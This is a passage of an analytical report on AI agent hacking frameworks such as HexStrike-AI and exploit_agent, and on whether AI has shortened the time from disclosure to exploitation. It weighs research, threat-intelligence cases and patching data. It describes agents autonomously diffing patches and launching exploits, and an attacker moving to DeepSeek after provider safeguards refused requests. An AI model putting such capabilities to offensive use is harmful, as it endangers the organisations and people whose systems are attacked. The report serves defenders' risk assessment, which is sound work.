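ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. Two months later it discontinued the open-source version because of the attacks and removed it from GitHub. By then the project had more than 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks. Independent copies stayed online, and ThreatBook could only warn that they might not be safe.

The attacker in Microsoft's case did not need a copy because they had already replaced the CyberStrikeAI console with a modified version of ARTEX in the month before the report.

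The withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI may still have some effect over time. Debatty's trial suggests that such tools quickly become outdated without maintenance, and anyone who keeps a copy will have to maintain it themselves.

### The argument over open release

Osama defended HexStrike-AI to iTnews, saying that attackers were adopting automation anyway and defenders needed the same speed. He accepted that attackers would use such tools to shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation, but he expected defenders to use the same technology to detect, respond and patch faster. He did not answer questions from SC Media, which instead quoted the project's LinkedIn post. The post made the same argument and urged companies to automate patching, invest in AI-driven defences and monitor criminal forums, much as Check Point had.

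AI agents can help defenders find weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents test a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces. But some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, so many organisations could test their systems far more often.

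HexStrike-AI can find weaknesses, but it does not install updates. Citrix had already told NetScaler owners which versions were vulnerable, yet thousands of appliances still lacked the fix a week later. A faster scanner would have helped mainly owners who had forgotten they had an appliance or did not know how it was configured. For the rest, the slow part was arranging and installing the update.

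The comparison with Metasploit supports open release up to a point, since testers use Metasploit to check whether a flaw in their own systems is exploitable. But Osama himself distinguished the two, telling iTnews that Metasploit was a static collection while HexStrike was "giving life to hacking tools". A Metasploit user has to know which exploit suits the target and how to set it up. With an agent, the model makes that choice, as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the *PentestMCP* test, so the user needs to know less.

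This has led to the argument that open release helps unskilled attackers most. Italy's national incident response team, CSIRT Italia, wrote that agents let even attackers "with little structure" reach a level of effectiveness that once required skilled staff. The FortiGate campaign is the best example. TrendAI's three servers also fit this argument, since the experienced operator used AI least. APT31 does not, because a state-backed group has its own experts and presumably wanted to save their time.

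TrendAI could study its three cases because the attackers had left their servers exposed, which careful attackers seldom do. Public cases therefore probably make the users of these tools look less competent than they are.

The tools' mistakes limit what a novice can do against a single difficult target, such as a NetScaler appliance with a memory flaw, because a novice is the least able to notice a wrong command or a false report of success. The mistakes matter much less to someone who tries thousands of targets and keeps whichever ones they get into. A defender has to cover every system, stay within the agreed scope and check each alarm, so the same error rate is a bigger problem for the defender. This weakens Osama's case that both sides gain equally from the same tool.

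Keeping HexStrike-AI private might not have prevented much, because attackers have also managed without dedicated hacking frameworks. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that scanned millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits with the help of Claude Code and OpenClaw, both general-purpose agents. In July 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks analysed a campaign in which another attacker combined the DeepSeek model with an open-source agent and a public MCP server for finding and scanning targets.

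Companies that run models can refuse requests and close accounts, which the developer of a free program cannot do. The campaign that Palo Alto Networks analysed ran on DeepSeek. The attacker had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but attacked with neither, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had eventually disabled a linked account.

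## Whether AI has shortened the time from disclosure to attack

Check Point's prediction was about what security companies often call the "time to exploit". They use the phrase for several different intervals, and AI could shorten one without affecting the others.

### Four intervals

The time from disclosure to a working exploit ends when somebody has code that works, even if they never use it. The time from disclosure to the first attack ends when someone uses an exploit on a real target, and it is negative for a zero-day because the attack comes before disclosure. The time from disclosure to mass attack, when attackers begin hitting large numbers of systems, matters most to the average company, which is unlikely to be among the first victims. The time from the start of an attack to control of one machine does not depend on the disclosure date, and with a finished exploit it may be only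 seconds.

Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a case that shows how much these intervals can differ. In late August 2026, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers and used them as zero-days. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers and the company Huntress had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, probably using exploits built with help from language models.

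| Interval | CVE-2025-7775 in NetScaler | PaperCut flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to working exploit | Negative for the zero-day attackers; Rapid7 knew of no public exploit when it wrote its analysis | Negative for the zero-day attackers; within a day for researchers using language models |
| Disclosure to first attack | Negative | Negative |
| Disclosure to mass attack | Not established | Four days |
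| Start of attack to control of one machine | Only the forum claim of under ten minutes | Not established; from one foothold, attackers became domain administrator within minutes |

The claim that HexStrike-AI cut exploitation from days to under ten minutes probably sounds so dramatic because it compares the time needed to write an exploit with the time needed to run one. Days is a reasonable, even optimistic, estimate for a skilled person writing an exploit for a newly disclosed memory flaw, and under ten minutes is reasonable for running a finished exploit against one machine. The claim cannot describe the first attack on CVE-2025-7775, which came before Citrix disclosed the flaw, or mass attack, which depends on many attackers and many targets.

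### Exploits built in experiments

Experiments with AI agents provide a comparison for the literal reading, that an agent wrote the exploit in ten minutes. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 disclosed flaws. It exploited 87 per cent of them with the CVE descriptions and 7 per cent without. This was an early sign that disclosure itself helps an AI attacker, since the description supplies what the model is worst at finding. But the set was small, and the results do not show how quickly an agent could attack a new flaw in a product it had never seen.

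*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) covers more flaws and is closer in date to the NetScaler claims. Three agents tried to turn reports of 80 real web vulnerabilities into working exploits. They did reasonably well on simple flaws in software libraries, but consistently failed on flaws in services that need several components running together. Their exploit code often ran without triggering the flaw. Performance fell by more than 33 per cent when the agents had incomplete login information.

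Models improved a great deal over the following year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two universities, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote browser-engine exploits from public patches within hours. GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public when each came out. In a separate comparison by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 developed a complete exploit in 12 per cent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent. Most attempts failed, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

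The best-documented demonstration used previously unknown bugs rather than disclosed ones. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the security company XBOW used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to combine three such bugs in Chrome. The resulting attack ran code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. Google confirmed and fixed the bugs and paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward.

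XBOW built the chain in six days in August 2026 and spent about $40,000 on AI. The agents searched the source code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploit. Researchers chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to join. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built the chain with the agents, estimated that such work used to take a team of four about six to nine months. XBOW's own first Chrome chain had taken two months. The time saved is very large, but part of it came from what the researchers had learned over months of earlier work, including that first chain.

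### Why memory flaws are harder than web flaws

Many web flaws are mistakes in a program's logic, such as a missing permission check. A request that exploits such a flaw on one server will usually work on any other server with the same version and settings. The server replies in text, which a language model reads well, and a failed attempt normally leaves the server running, so an agent can adjust its request and try again.

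A memory overflow gives an agent much less useful feedback. Modern systems randomize their memory layout, and a wrong guess about it tends to crash the program without returning anything useful. Developing an exploit therefore usually requires a private copy of the product and tools for inspecting its memory. NetScaler's source code is not public, so anyone starting from Citrix's fix would have had to compare the compiled programs from before and after it, which are harder to read than the code of an open-source web application.

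Chrome is a harder target than NetScaler in one respect, since XBOW had to get through two layers of isolation. XBOW's six days therefore can't serve as an estimate for CVE-2025-7775. The "hours" that Mythos Preview needed are a better guide, but it was one of the strongest models of 2026 and was working on browsers whose source code is public. In August 2025, agents still failed to exploit many web flaws, and it is very unlikely that one of them wrote a reliable exploit for the NetScaler overflow in ten minutes. A forum user could well have started a scan or run somebody else's exploit in that time, but an ordinary script would have done either about as fast.

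### Google's evidence from real attacks

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication but still required a valid username and password. The flaw was a logic error: the developer had written an exception into the login check based on a mistaken assumption about what could be trusted.

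Google's evidence came from the exploit script, which contained tutorial-like explanations, an invented severity score and formatting typical of code written by language models. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. Google had "high confidence" that AI had supported both finding the flaw and writing the exploit, and noted that models are good at spotting this kind of contradiction in a program's logic, which conventional testing tools tend to miss.

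The criminals may never have used the exploit successfully. Google thought its discovery might have prevented this, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told Axios in *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* that for every zero-day traced to AI "there are probably many more out there". His claim is plausible because an attacker can easily delete the kind of comments that linked this exploit to AI, but it is a guess about cases nobody has seen.

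The May report also contains stronger evidence about HexStrike-AI than APT31's prompts to Gemini. A suspected Chinese group used the tool against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, along with a memory system that tracked its findings. The group used another framework, Strix, to find and confirm vulnerabilities. Google described reconnaissance and testing, so the case shows that the group used HexStrike-AI against real targets, but not that it broke into them.

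On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding a system designed to shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Two months earlier, it had said that it had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline in real use. The system, a program called exploit_agent connected to several language models, was on a server that an attacker had left exposed. Markovic (2026) explains in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the program compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it.

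The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, as well as data stolen from victims. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and one described the program as a "pilot". Information about the victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

This is far better evidence than a forum post, because Google could examine the program and there were real victims. Still, the attacker also guessed passwords, so the stolen data does not prove that exploit_agent's exploits worked. The server's contents also do not show how soon after a patch the attacks began. The program targeted web applications, the easier kind of problem. Google thinks attackers may gain more from using models on patched flaws than on unknown ones, because a patch limits how much code the model has to search.

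### Public records of disclosures and attacks

Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack. If AI were speeding up attacks in general, such records should eventually show it. The number of disclosures more than doubled, from 39,638 CVE records in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The share rated high or critical rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent between July and October 2026.

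For that measurement, Lbath and colleagues used CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, including only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record. They also checked public collections of exploit code. The table shows their results alongside figures they cite from Mandiant (Google's incident-response business) and the security company VulnCheck.

| Source | Measure | Are zero-days counted? | Result |
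|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from CVE record to CISA listing | Yes | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Share of those flaws listed on or before the day of the record | Yes | 24 to 30 per cent a year, with no trend |
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from CVE record to first public exploit code | Not a measure of attacks | 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025; 5 days in 2026 |
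| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | Yes, at least in 2025 | 63 days in 2018–19; 5 in 2023; an estimated −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of disclosure | Yes | Flat |

Mandiant's average, which looks like the strongest evidence of acceleration, can only fall below zero if it includes attacks that came before the patch, and a few early zero-days can lower it a lot. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws five days after the patch and three flaws 35 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, but the median is still five days, and nobody who waited for the patch has become any faster. AI also can't explain most of the decline in Mandiant's average, which had fallen from 63 days to five by 2023, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

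The flat medians also have weaknesses. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue when it has reliable evidence of an attack, which may be well after the attack began. A flaw that is exploited quietly may never be listed, and private exploit code does not appear in public collections. CISA also lists each flaw only once, so the date does not show whether one careful intruder used it or a campaign hit thousands of companies. CVE-2025-7775 entered the catalogue on the day Citrix disclosed it, so it counts as zero days, and it would still do so if attackers had later used HexStrike-AI to break into every exposed appliance.

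Lbath and colleagues included only records published up to mid-July 2026, to give every flaw enough time to appear in the catalogue. Their attack figures therefore don't cover the PaperCut flaws or most of the quarter in which Google found exploit_agent.

In contrast, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 30 September 2026, says in its summary that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of discovery and exploitation. According to Markovic, Google found that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August, and that zero-day exploits reached 22 in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

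That average agrees with *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), which counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. So August was far above the usual level, though it was only one month. Google's counts and the flat medians can both be right, because attackers can exploit twice as many flaws without exploiting any of them sooner.

More exploit code does not necessarily mean more attacks either. Google warned defenders about large numbers of exploits written by language models "that are claimed to work but don't". Lbath and colleagues considered two explanations for the unchanged intervals: defenders may have handled more findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways the catalogues capture. The records do not yet show which is correct.

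### How quickly defenders patch

How much attackers gain from working faster depends on how many appliances are still vulnerable. Shadowserver's count of appliances exposed to CVE-2025-7775 fell by 71 per cent in a week, from about 28,000 to about 8,000. If owners dealt with a constant share of the remaining appliances each day, that share was about 16 per cent, and the count halved in just under four days.

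At that rate, an attacker with a working exploit ten minutes after disclosure would have found nearly all 28,000 appliances still vulnerable. The number would have fallen to about 23,400 after one day, 11,400 after five days and 8,000 after a week. Cutting the time needed to develop an exploit from five days to one would have doubled the number of targets, while cutting it from one day to ten minutes would have added only a fifth.

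The true pace was certainly less even than this, and some of the fall may come from owners taking appliances offline or hiding them from scanners. The count also doesn't show whether attackers had entered an appliance before its owner installed the patch, which closes the hole but does not remove a webshell.

NetScaler owners patched quickly by the usual standards. In older research that Lbath and colleagues cite, fixes took 27 days to reach half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines through silent automatic updates, and 41 days through manual ones. They also cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

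### The case for patching within hours

Those who want companies to patch within hours point to what models can already do. Anthropic's browser experiment started from public patches, so attackers can start work on an exploit as soon as a fix is released. exploit_agent applies the same idea to web applications without waiting for a person. Supporters of fast patching expect the change to appear in the catalogues only after the damage is done, too late for companies that waited for proof.

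The opposing view is that attackers were already exploiting flaws quickly without AI. The median time to a CISA listing was between two and five days in 2022, and attackers exploited NetScaler before the fix existed, with no sign of AI. A company that took a month to patch its remote-access gateway was therefore already at serious risk well before HexStrike-AI appeared. Lbath and colleagues note that no source yet attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

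The second view is better supported as an account of the past, but it doesn't justify patching slowly. Lbath and colleagues themselves suggest that the time it takes to deploy a fix may now be the critical delay, and they advise companies to install updates by default. Aiming to patch appliances at the edge of the network within hours was already sensible in 2025, because the danger came from ordinary attackers.

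Applying that target to everything is much harder. CVE records reached 16,949 in October 2026, nearly 550 a day, and a hurried update can take a service down. Companies have coped by fixing first the flaws that attackers are known to use, which works as long as attackers ignore most of the others. Writing an exploit used to take so much skilled labour that many flaws were not worth the trouble. If programs like exploit_agent greatly reduce that labour, attackers may turn to flaws that companies have safely left for later. The companies would then be in more danger even if the first attacks came no sooner.
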